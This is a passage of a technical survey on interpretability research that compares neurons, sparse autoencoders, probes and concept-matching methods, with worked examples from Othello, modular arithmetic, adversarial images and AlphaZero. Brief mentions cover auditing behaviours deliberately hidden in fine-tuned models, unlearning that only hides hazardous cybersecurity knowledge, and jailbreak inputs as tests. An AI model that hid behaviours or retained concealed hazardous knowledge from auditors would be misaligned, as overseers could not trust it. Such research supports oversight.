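The simulation test is harder. A language model predicts the neuron's activation for each token, and the researchers put these predictions into the running model in place of the real activations. The share of damage that this repairs is

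(L_ablated − L_simulated) / (L_ablated − L_best),

where L_ablated is the loss without the neuron, L_simulated is the loss with the predictions, and L_best is the loss with the best repair the test allows. The average recovery was 73 per cent, for strong activations. The denominator matters. If ablation raises the loss by 0.20, the best repair takes back 0.10 and the simulation takes back 0.073, the score is 73 per cent, but the simulation has undone only 37 per cent of the original damage. Even so, a description that can partly stand in for a neuron is much better evidence than one that merely sounds right.

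The agents could also use the descriptions to write new texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is a good check on whether a description correctly states what activates a neuron, since it doesn't depend on which examples are in the collection.

### What neurons add to the residual stream

A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs may still have a consistent effect. Shone and Dunlap argue this for neurons in general, using the example of a "John" neuron that responds both to a password-cracking program and to questions about the Gospels. They read each neuron's output vector with the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that the vector makes the model more likely to write. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

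Whether the "John" neuron has one job or two depends partly on what counts as a job. The neuron outputs the same name each time, but the two Johns have nothing else in common, and a researcher looking for the model's knowledge of the Bible would need to know about both. The 1 per cent figure also applies only to concepts that the lens can detect.

Two other findings by Shone and Dunlap address older objections. When they moved neurons' outputs to different layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which makes it easier to relate neurons in different layers. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Information can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be readable.

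In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons as ready-made tools for detecting harmful text and steering models. They chose the neurons using their most activating passages, automatic descriptions and lens readouts, with no labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled data. Their output vectors worked about as well as trained steering vectors, which researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour.

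Neurons have also been useful for comparing two versions of a model. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had deliberately hidden in the fine-tuned model. They applied the same approach to models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

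A description based on the normal activations of a neuron or learned feature may not predict what happens when somebody steers with it, for example by multiplying its activation by 4. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer well for their own task but steer towards an unrelated one when added together. He searched for these vectors on purpose, so they do not show how often neurons behave this way.

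### What counts as one job

Cammarata's 90 per cent, the most quoted figure in this debate, depends on judgement calls, as he says in a long note. One is how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, so a low threshold increases the number of things it is counted as encoding. Another is whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing. When he studied some smaller samples more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

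Some neurons appeared to have second jobs only because of errors in the tools. A program that judged each activation from the preceding text listed unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron, which was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next. This supports Cammarata's complaint that weak tools make neurons look messier than they are. It also shows how easily a sympathetic reader can find a connection afterwards. A fair test would first set rules for what counts as one job, then have people who don't know the hypothesis apply them to real neurons and to random mixtures of neurons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a general reason to include neurons from a network with random weights, which can also yield plausible explanations.

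### Whether sparsity holds across models

Tigges and colleagues' 92.2 per cent figure comes from one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and covers only the experts that the router chooses. The model also has a shared expert that processes every token. inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8 per cent, but left the whole shared expert intact. When the shared expert is counted, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons. This is consistent with a shared expert of 512 neurons, because (320 + 512)/(4,096 + 512) is about 0.18. Ranking the neurons from the chosen and shared experts together lowers the share kept to 12 per cent for the same rise in loss.

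The same study measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 per cent. Seventeen of them were dense models, which send every token through the same MLP blocks. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
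| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold.

These numbers are compatible with each neuron being readable, but they imply that a complete account would be very long. If each of the 286,000 neurons needed a ten-word description, explaining a single token would take nearly 3 million words. Arora and colleagues needed only 200 neurons because they were explaining just the model's preference for one verb form over another, and they set all the other neurons to their average activations. The larger counts are the numbers of neurons needed to keep the model's predictions on ordinary text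 nearly unchanged when all the others are set to zero. Using averages instead of zeros might well lower these counts, because zero ablation can itself do a lot of damage.

A 2.9 per cent rise in loss can be significant because loss falls slowly as models get more training. In a family of models whose loss falls by 3 per cent each time the training compute doubles, that rise would be equivalent to training with about half the compute. So "nearly unchanged" may be too generous a description of a model that has lost its weaker activations.

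The router may also make neurons look more selective. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. Grouping the same tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, which suggests that much of the sorting happens before the neurons receive any input. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

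### Unfamiliar text and complex behaviour

People interpret models partly to predict how they will behave in untested situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the choice of text is therefore crucial to the Goodfire results. The post recommends tests on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, random strings of words, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. It also suggests, as a useful minimum standard, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

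The evidence on neurons so far is weakest for inputs unlike the text used to describe them. Descriptions of BERT's neurons changed between datasets, so a description that works for a neuron on ordinary web text could fail on a jailbreak. Testing the neuron on newly written texts goes somewhat beyond the original collection, but those texts are written to fit the description, so they are unlikely to reveal an unexpected use.

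Even with an accurate description of every neuron, researchers would still have to explain how the neurons combine. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the field needs principled ways to group them. When they ranked the connections between neurons on the subject-verb agreement task, they needed about 100,000 of them to get above 80 per cent faithfulness, even though such agreement is one of the simplest things a language model does. Nobody has yet shown that the same approach can explain behaviour like deciding to deceive a user over several steps.

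### Superposition in the residual stream

Readable neurons don't rule out superposition elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, at least in well-trained models that are near full capacity. The residual stream needs much more compression. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons (32 layers of 14,336), which all write to a residual stream with only 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors can't all be perpendicular.

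Linsefors also argues from the interference between overlapping directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/64, and with 100 other features active, the combined error is about ten times that, or 0.16. A neuron with a threshold can ignore an error of this size. If the neurons were also in superposition, they would add their own interference, and she thinks the extra storage would probably not be worth the correction needed. She also notes that adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which splits a model's weights into simple parts, found fewer live parts in the MLP blocks than there were neurons. This is suggestive, but some of those parts seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, so the true number of functions could be higher.

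*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* also treats superposition and polysemantic neurons as separate ideas. Separating them narrows the dispute, because Goodfire's results are about neurons, while most published SAEs for language models work on the residual stream, which has no neurons. Both sides could be right about the part of the model they study.

A neuron that does mix meanings also doesn't have to be handed over to an SAE. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split neurons using only the model's weights. Multiplying a neuron's weight vector by the output vocabulary gives one score s for each token. They observed that neurons with a single coherent meaning have scores with high kurtosis,

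kurtosis = E[(s − μ)⁴] / σ⁴,

where μ is the mean score and σ the standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when a few scores are far from the rest. With ten tokens, scores of 10 for one and 0 for the other nine give 8.1, while five scores of 1 and five of −1 give 1. Their method, ROTATE, rotates the weights to find directions with high kurtosis. It needs no text and never runs the model, and its parts come from the neuron's own weights, so there is no second network to train on activations. The likely cost is that it favours meanings tied to particular words, and could miss a neuron that tracks something like position in a sentence.

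### SAEs against simpler methods

Doubts about SAEs began well before interest in neurons revived. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a leading SAE into one layer usually made a language model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The ordinary scale on which papers reported loss tended to obscure this. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because low losses are much harder to reach.

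Two prominent SAE researchers replied. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on SAEs for GPT-4, largely agreed but proposed also judging SAEs on explainability, meaning whether people can state exactly when each feature activates. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that the field didn't know how to evaluate SAEs, but guessed that they could still be useful. Both researchers defended SAEs as tools, which is much easier than defending them as complete descriptions of a model.

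Arora and colleagues note that supervised methods often outperform sparse dictionaries, such as those learned by sparse autoencoders (SAEs). One study they cite compared methods for detecting and steering concepts in Gemma-2 models. Plain prompting worked best for steering. The best methods for detection included a direction found by subtracting the average activation without a concept from the average with it. SAEs were not competitive on either task. In the second study they cite, Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with ordinary probes in conditions where SAEs might help, including small training sets, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. The SAE probes did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage.

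Google DeepMind's interpretability team published similar results in March 2025. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts absent from the training data. Linear probes on the model's activations did better than probes on SAE features. Training SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap. The team then made basic research on SAEs a lower priority but kept SAEs as one of their tools.

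None of these tests shows that neurons are better than SAE features. They compare SAEs with methods that use labels or instructions, and Shone and Dunlap's neurons usually do worse than trained classifiers too. All of the tests also start with concepts chosen in advance, so they can't measure an SAE's main attraction, which is that it can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for.

In 2026, learned tools had their clearest success in finding the unexpected. The successful tool was the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to audit Claude models, including one on which SAEs gave auditors no reliable help.

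### Matching the unit to the job

The results so far suggest the following starting points:

| Job | Try first | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a known concept, with labelled examples | A probe on the whole representation | Usually more accurate than neurons or SAE features |
| Detect a known concept, without labels | Neurons with matching descriptions | Better than keyword search, and no training |
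| Trace how MLP blocks produce an answer | Neurons | Small circuits with no reconstruction error |
| Compare a model before and after fine-tuning | Neurons | The same nodes exist in both versions |
| Look for unknown concepts in the residual stream | SAE features | The residual stream has no neurons or natural axes |
| Get a quick hypothesis about one representation | A natural language autoencoder | Can express relationships, not just single words |

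The fourth row gives probably the strongest practical argument for neurons. An SAE trained on the original model may reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations badly, and a new SAE would learn a different dictionary even if the model had hardly changed. Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 keeps its place in the network after fine-tuning, so any change in its weights or activations comes from the model rather than from a new dictionary.

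It is worth tracing circuits with neurons even when a team prefers transcoders or SAEs. Arora and colleagues criticize recent work on circuits for leaving out this comparison, so nobody knows how much the learned features add. Running it takes little extra work because the model already computes the neuron activations. If 200 neurons explain a behaviour as well as 200 features, the features are worth the extra training and the errors they introduce only if they are easier to understand. People who haven't seen the expected answer should judge that.

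## Checking learned factors against human concepts

Nearly every method for naming a node takes its names from people, whether from annotators' labels, a language model's vocabulary or a researcher's guess. If no name fits, the node may be a jumble. But it may also track a perfectly regular factor that doesn't line up with the concepts people tried. This can happen in four ways, which call for different responses:

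| Mismatch | Example | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| The factor cuts across human categories | A network groups the discs in a board game by whose turn it is, not by colour | Try other labels |
| The factor is finer or coarser than the human concept | A feature responds to orange anywhere on a bird, while annotators label each body part separately | Combine features or redraw the categories |
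| People cannot perceive the factor | Faint pixel patterns predict what a photograph shows | Test it with another network |
| People could grasp the factor but have no word for it | A chess program relies on ideas that grandmasters have not named | Teach it by example or coin a word |

### Mine and yours in Othello

The best-studied case of the first mismatch comes from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and flip each other's discs. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million games made of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves such as "A4", not the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time.

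Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20 per cent, not much better than the 27 to 29 per cent on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7 per cent. The researchers concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation by changing the labels. They used the same network but asked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These are the best accuracies across the layers:

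| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

To see why the first probe fails, suppose one direction in the network holds m = 1 for "mine" and m = −1 for "yours". A disc that stays black has m = 1 on Black's turns and m = −1 on White's, and a disc that stays white has the reverse. Both colours produce both values equally often, so no threshold on m can separate them. Suppose a second direction holds t = 1 on Black's turns and t = −1 on White's. A disc is then black when m and t have the same sign, and only a nonlinear probe can read that relationship.

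The 75 per cent is also less impressive given that about 53 per cent of the squares are empty. A probe that identified all of those and got half of the rest right by chance would score about 76 per cent.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rule for a legal move depends only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's. Encoding ownership therefore lets the network use one rule for both players, whereas it would need a separate rule for each if it encoded discs as black and white.

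Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network uses this factor. In 1,000 positions, they added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream to change the owner of one disc, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The change reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly fewer than with the more complicated edits based on nonlinear probes.

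Ownership doesn't explain everything the network does. Late in the game, the network often computes the legal moves in a layer before the one where the full board becomes readable, which suggests that it also has a shortcut. Still, the original probe failed because of the researchers' labels, and its accuracy gave no sign of this. When a linear probe fails and a nonlinear one succeeds, it is worth listing the variables that a simple program for the task would use and trying them as labels.

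### Circles in modular addition

In a second example, from arithmetic, the learned factor was one that mathematicians had already named. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2 because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered small transformers trained on this task and found that the models turn addition into rotation around a circle.

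The network represents each number n by cos(ωn) and sin(ωn), where the frequency ω sets how far around the circle each step of 1 goes. It combines two numbers with identities such as

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb).

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) describes the last step as giving each possible answer c a score of cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer.

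On a 12-hour clock with steps of 30 degrees, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which is the same as 60, the position of 2. The answer 2 scores 1, but its neighbour 3 scores 0.87, so the margin is narrow. Adding a second frequency with steps of 150 degrees gives 2 a total of 2 and 3 a total of 0. The runners-up are now 0 and 4, each with a total of 1.

Someone might try to interpret a node that holds cos(150° × n) by listing the numbers that activate it most. The list would start with 0, 5, 7, 2 and 10. These numbers aren't all even, all prime or all large, so the node would look polysemantic. Its meaning becomes obvious only when someone plots its activation as a wave.

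Even researchers who know about such waves can pick the wrong ones. Networks also learn modular multiplication, but earlier analyses found a mixture of nearly all frequencies, which suggested that the networks used a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this mixture to the use of waves suited to addition. Multiplication becomes addition if each number is replaced by its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to give that number. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from the zeroth to the fifth are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so 2 is the second power and 4 is the fourth. Multiplying 2 by 4 adds these exponents and gives the sixth power, which is 1, the same as the remainder when 8 is divided by 7. When the numbers are arranged in this order, the network's representation uses only a few frequencies and its neurons fall into clean groups.

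### Image features that people cannot see

A different set of labels won't help if people can't see the factor. An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many such changes work by altering "non-robust features", patterns in the data that predict the label well but are easy to disturb.

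In their framework, a feature f is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label y, which is 1 or −1. It is robust if this remains true after the worst change an attacker is allowed to make. Suppose that one feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, another is 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift either by 0.3. The sign of either feature correctly identifies every animal if the attacker does nothing. The attacker can lower a cat's first feature only to 0.7, but can lower its second to −0.2, which indicates a dog. Ordinary training includes no attacker, so it doesn't discourage a network from using the second feature.

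In the main experiment, the researchers altered each training photograph slightly so that an existing network assigned it to a different class, then used that class as its label. A photograph of a dog, changed invisibly, might be labelled "cat". The labels look wrong to a person, yet a new network trained only on these images did well on ordinary photographs with correct labels. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes a version in which the new labels were random, so only the invisible patterns could predict them. In the other version, visible features also predicted the new labels, but relying on them would give the wrong class on ordinary photographs. The networks learned the invisible patterns in both versions.

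The reverse experiment removed non-robust features from the training images. Networks trained on the edited images were harder to fool but less accurate on natural images, so the removed features, which people can't see, had been contributing to accuracy.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* separates adversarial examples that use predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some invisible features are small patterns entangled with visible ones, while others are accidental patterns in the dataset.

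People usually describe a node by looking at the images that activate it most, which can mislead them. If a node responds to a pattern people cannot see, those images might still all show dogs, and a person would call it a dog detector. Training another network on the pattern, as Ilyas and colleagues did, can show that the pattern is predictive, but not what it is. It is also unclear whether people should want to adopt such features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether we would use them in our own categories if we could recognise them.

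### Matching features to annotations, then changing one attribute

Given a list of human concepts, researchers can measure how well a dictionary of features fits it. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for SAEs trained on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. Their annotations came from CUB, which has bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes, and COCO, which has everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object.

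They treat each SAE feature as on or off for an image and compare it with a concept's labels using

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is precision (the share of the feature's images that have the concept) and R is recall (the share of the concept's images that activate the feature). If ten images show a striped belly and a feature is on for six of them and nothing else, P is 1, R is 0.6 and F1 is 0.75.

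Because SAEs often split a concept between features, the researchers also match each concept with groups of up to three features. They choose one feature, set aside the images it accounts for, and look for another that covers the rest. If a second feature is active for the other four striped bellies and one plain belly, the pair covers all ten with one mistake, and F1 rises to 0.95. These groups consistently fitted the concepts better than single features did.

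A match can still be an accident of the photographs, since a "sports ball" feature might really respond to tennis courts. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to change one attribute at a time. After removing failed edits, they had 2,933 pairs of bird images, in which, say, a solid breast becomes a spotted one, and 2,534 pairs of scenes in which an object disappears. Their score is

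Δ_add − Δ_rem,

where Δ_add is the average change, from off to on, in the features matched to the added attribute, and Δ_rem is the same for the removed attribute. Suppose that in 100 pairs the "spotted" features switch on 60 times and off 5 times, while the "solid" features switch off 40 times and on 10 times. Then Δ_add is 0.55, Δ_rem is −0.30 and the score is 0.85. The maximum is 2, or 1 if the edits only remove things.

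This score fell to nearly zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations, as it should, while a popular score for whether each feature has a single meaning hardly changed. Even an untrained SAE matches more concepts when it has more features, so the researchers subtract its score from the trained SAE's.

The two tests sometimes gave different results. For top-k SAEs trained on CLIP's representations of birds, the match with the labels kept improving up to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Across SAEs, the two measures were positively correlated on the birds. On the scenes, they were almost uncorrelated for groups of features and negatively correlated for single features. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. A good F1 score in a very large dictionary is weak evidence that features encode an attribute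 unless someone has also tested how they respond when the attribute is changed.

Individual failures are more informative than the averages because they show the kind of mismatch. For "orange upperparts", three of the four top images showed birds with orange underparts, so the features were coarser than the annotation. For "sports ball", all four top images were about tennis, but one had no visible ball. For "purple underparts", which are very rare, none of the top four images was correct. For "striped breast", one apparent error came from a wrong label.

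The edits are imperfect too. When the researchers rechecked a sample of bird pairs that their automatic filter had passed, they rejected about 11 per cent. The method also can't assess features that have no annotation, so it leaves out invisible and unnamed factors.

### Comparing two sets of concepts as cones

Human concepts and SAE features can also be compared as directions. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) takes the human directions from concept bottleneck models, whose nodes people label in advance. Both these models and SAEs build representations by adding directions with non-negative weights. Everything a set of directions can build this way forms a cone.

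For each human concept direction v, they look for the sparse combination of SAE directions D that comes closest to it:

minimise ‖v − αᵀD‖² + λ Σ_i α_i, with every α_i ≥ 0.

Coverage is the squared length of these approximations divided by the squared length of the original concepts. With two SAE directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and no sparsity penalty, the concept (0.6, 0.8) has a coverage of 1 because it lies inside their cone. The concept (0.6, −0.8) would need a negative weight, so its closest approximation in the cone is (0.6, 0), which gives a coverage of 0.36.

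Rocchi and colleagues compared trained top-k SAEs with random ones. These are two of their six comparisons:

| Image model and dataset | SAE | Coverage | R² | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, birds | Trained | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| | Random | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | Trained | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| | Random | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

R² measures how well a weighted sum of SAE features predicts the activations of the human concepts. F1 measures whether the SAE features most active on an image correspond to the human concepts most active on it.

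Coverage ranks the random SAEs, which have learned nothing, above the trained ones, probably because random directions point everywhere and their cone contains almost anything. The other two columns rank the SAEs correctly but give very different results for the trained ones. On the birds, the trained features contain nearly all the information needed to predict the human concepts, but they divide it up differently, so the most active features hardly ever correspond to the most active concepts. Much of the 0.96 comes from the image model itself, since random features reach 0.85.

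The best compromise between these measures used about twice as many features as the representation has dimensions. Rocchi and colleagues don't treat the human concepts as the truth, because those concepts reflect a particular vocabulary and its annotators. A feature outside the human cone might be an error or something nobody labelled.

### When a missing concept makes the others inconsistent

In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) propose a way to tell that a list of concepts is incomplete. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, the distance to the North Pole and the distance to the South Pole. The traveller expects one distance to rise as the other falls. But diving into the ocean reduces both, because it changes depth, a concept the traveller lacks.

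To look for such contradictions, the researchers train a concept bottleneck model on the known concepts, an SAE on the same representations and an ordinary classifier on the task. They define the similarity of two directions q and d as

qᵀFd / √(qᵀFq × dᵀFd),

where F is the average of p(1 − p)ggᵀ over inputs that the classifier finds hard to decide. Here p is the classifier's predicted probability and g is the gradient of its score. Two directions are similar if steps along them tend to change the classifier's score in the same way.

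An SAE feature "frustrates" a pair of known concepts if the sign of the concepts' similarity differs from the sign of the product of their similarities to the feature. Suppose two concepts have a similarity of −0.5, but their similarities to a feature are 0.6 and 0.7. The product, 0.42, is positive, so the feature links two concepts that should be opposed. The pair's frustration is the largest such product over all the features. The measure works only if the classifier is nonlinear. With a purely linear classifier, g would point the same way for every input, so every similarity would be 1 or −1 and the signs would always agree.

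In 600 simulated datasets, concept bottleneck models were 69.9 per cent accurate when hidden concepts contradicted the known ones, 71.8 per cent when they agreed with them, and 78.3 per cent when the two were unrelated. Ordinary classifiers were about 94 per cent accurate in all three cases. Average frustration was 0.037 in the contradictory datasets, 0.028 in the consistent ones and 0.016 in the unrelated ones. The difference in frustration is real, but one could not infer much from a single score.

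The researchers also tried two real tasks. In each, they trained one model with two known concepts and another with a third concept added:

| Task | Concept added | Frustration before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting sarcastic headlines | Intensity of sentiment | 0.045, 0.005 | 72.8%, 80.5% |
| Telling gulls from terns | Solid wing pattern | 0.068, 0.006 | 63.9%, 75.5% |

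For headlines, the known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, which are opposites, although both are associated with intensity. Frustration fell in both tasks (p = 0.0488 for each). Accuracy rose, but the gains were not statistically significant (p = 0.058 and 0.097).

This is weak evidence for a tool meant to discover concepts. Each p-value comes from ten overlapping splits of one dataset and falls just under the usual threshold. The researchers also knew the third concept beforehand and chose it because it fitted the pattern. In a convincing test, they would start with a frustrating feature that nobody had named, work out what it represents, and show on new data that adding it helps.

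### Asking people and networks the same question

The methods above depend on a list of concepts, but researchers can also derive the human factors from behaviour. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) uses 4.7 million human choices, covering 1,854 objects, from a task in which a person sees three pictures and picks the odd one out.

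They simulated 20 million choices for the network, an image classifier called VGG-16. For each set of three images, they computed the dot product of each pair's activations in the last hidden layer and counted the image outside the most similar pair as the odd one out. If dog and cat score 8, dog and car 3, and cat and car 2, the choice is the car. They then fitted the same kind of model to the human and network choices, giving each object a few non-negative scores that predict which pictures go together. The fitted models had 68 dimensions for the human choices and 70 for the network's.

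Many of the network's dimensions looked familiar, with labels such as "food-related", "round" and "green". They also passed the usual checks. Heatmaps highlighted sensible parts of each image, images generated to maximise a dimension showed the expected things, and edits to colour, shape and background mostly had the predicted effects.

In a direct comparison, the human and network similarities had a correlation of only 0.55. The best-matched pair of dimensions had a correlation of 0.80. The network's "animal" dimension was very low for some pictures of animals and high for cages, mesh and some natural objects. The human dimensions were mostly semantic, while the network's were more often visual or mixed. The four other networks tested showed the same visual bias, though it was smaller in CLIP, which learns from images with captions.

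A factor can have a sensible name and a set of top images and still differ from the human one on many other images. The images on which the two dimensions disagree are the ones to examine. However, the researchers used the dot product as a stand-in for a judgement, and a different measure of similarity could produce somewhat different dimensions.

A newer method makes this approach possible without millions of choices. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, start from any table of similarities S and look for a table of non-negative scores W such that

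S ≈ WWᵀ.

If a lion scores (1, 0) on "animal" and "round", a ball (0, 1) and a curled-up hedgehog (1, 1), the hedgehog has a similarity of 1 to each of the others, and the lion and the ball have a similarity of 0. The method hides some of the similarities and chooses the number of dimensions that best predicts them.

Across human judgements, brain recordings, word associations and CLIP, the method found between 2 and 268 dimensions, which accounted for a median of 88 per cent of the variance in the densely sampled datasets. The dimensions recurred across random starts, with an average reliability above 0.82 in every dataset. Only 1.27 per cent of word pairs in the word associations had a link, yet the dimensions predicted people's separate ratings of the words, with correlations from 0.59 for familiarity to 0.84 for pleasantness. The method analyses each dataset separately, so researchers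 have to match the dimensions of a person and a network afterwards.

### Whether representations converge

If better networks all learned the same factors, researchers might have to match them to human concepts only once. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks are converging on a shared model of the reality behind their data. The paper gives three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

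Huh and colleagues mainly compare networks by their nearest neighbours. For each item, they list the k most similar items according to each network and calculate the share that the two lists have in common. Vision models that did well on more tasks shared more neighbours with each other. Language models that were better at predicting text also shared more neighbours with vision models when the language models received captions and the vision models received the matching pictures. But the highest overlap between language and vision models was only about 0.16 out of 1. With 1,000 items and ten neighbours each, unrelated lists would share about 0.01, so 0.16 is far above chance but also far from a common representation. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap above chance or the gap below full overlap matters more.

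A later reanalysis, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), found that the size of a network can inflate such scores. After a correction for size, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. The evidence now supports this narrower claim better than the original one.

Studies of small networks also give mixed evidence on whether different networks learn the same features. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures learned the same kind of periodic features as transformers that received the numbers as tokens. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier studies which found that simple multilayer networks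 used many more frequencies than transformers did and that changing the training settings could produce a different circuit. The paper argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies this variety. Networks may therefore use the same method even if their individual nodes do different things.

Different networks can also learn the same factors without those factors matching human concepts. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others with different architectures and training data. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that this happens because the networks have learned the same non-robust features, which people cannot see.

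### Teaching people a machine's concept

When a factor is perceptible but unfamiliar, people may be able to learn it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, using AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for directions in its activations that separated the line of play it chose from lines it considered and rejected. They kept a direction only if it passed two filters. First, an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero had to improve on new positions after training on examples of the concept the direction represented, which showed that the concept was teachable. Second, the direction had to be easier to build from AlphaZero's own games than from human games, which suggested that the concept was new to people.

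Four grandmasters then solved positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves for those positions, and solved new positions for the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

This is encouraging, but the players might have improved because they got used to the format or to AlphaZero's general style. Suppose players solve 6 of 20 positions before the lesson and 10 afterwards, while similar players who study AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions go from 6 to 9. Only one of the four extra solutions would then be due to the concept. Four players are also too few to estimate the effect reliably.

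Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words. They add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the vector that represents it, using examples of the behaviour they want. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. People already have both concepts, so the experiments show that a new word can steer a model but not whether it can convey an unfamiliar idea to a person.

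A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), asked models to explain their new words. To check an explanation, the researchers put it in the prompt in place of the word and measured whether the behaviour stayed the same. Some explanations that passed contained "machine-only synonyms", words that seem unrelated to people but affect the model in the same way, so an explanation can pass this test without helping a person understand the new word.

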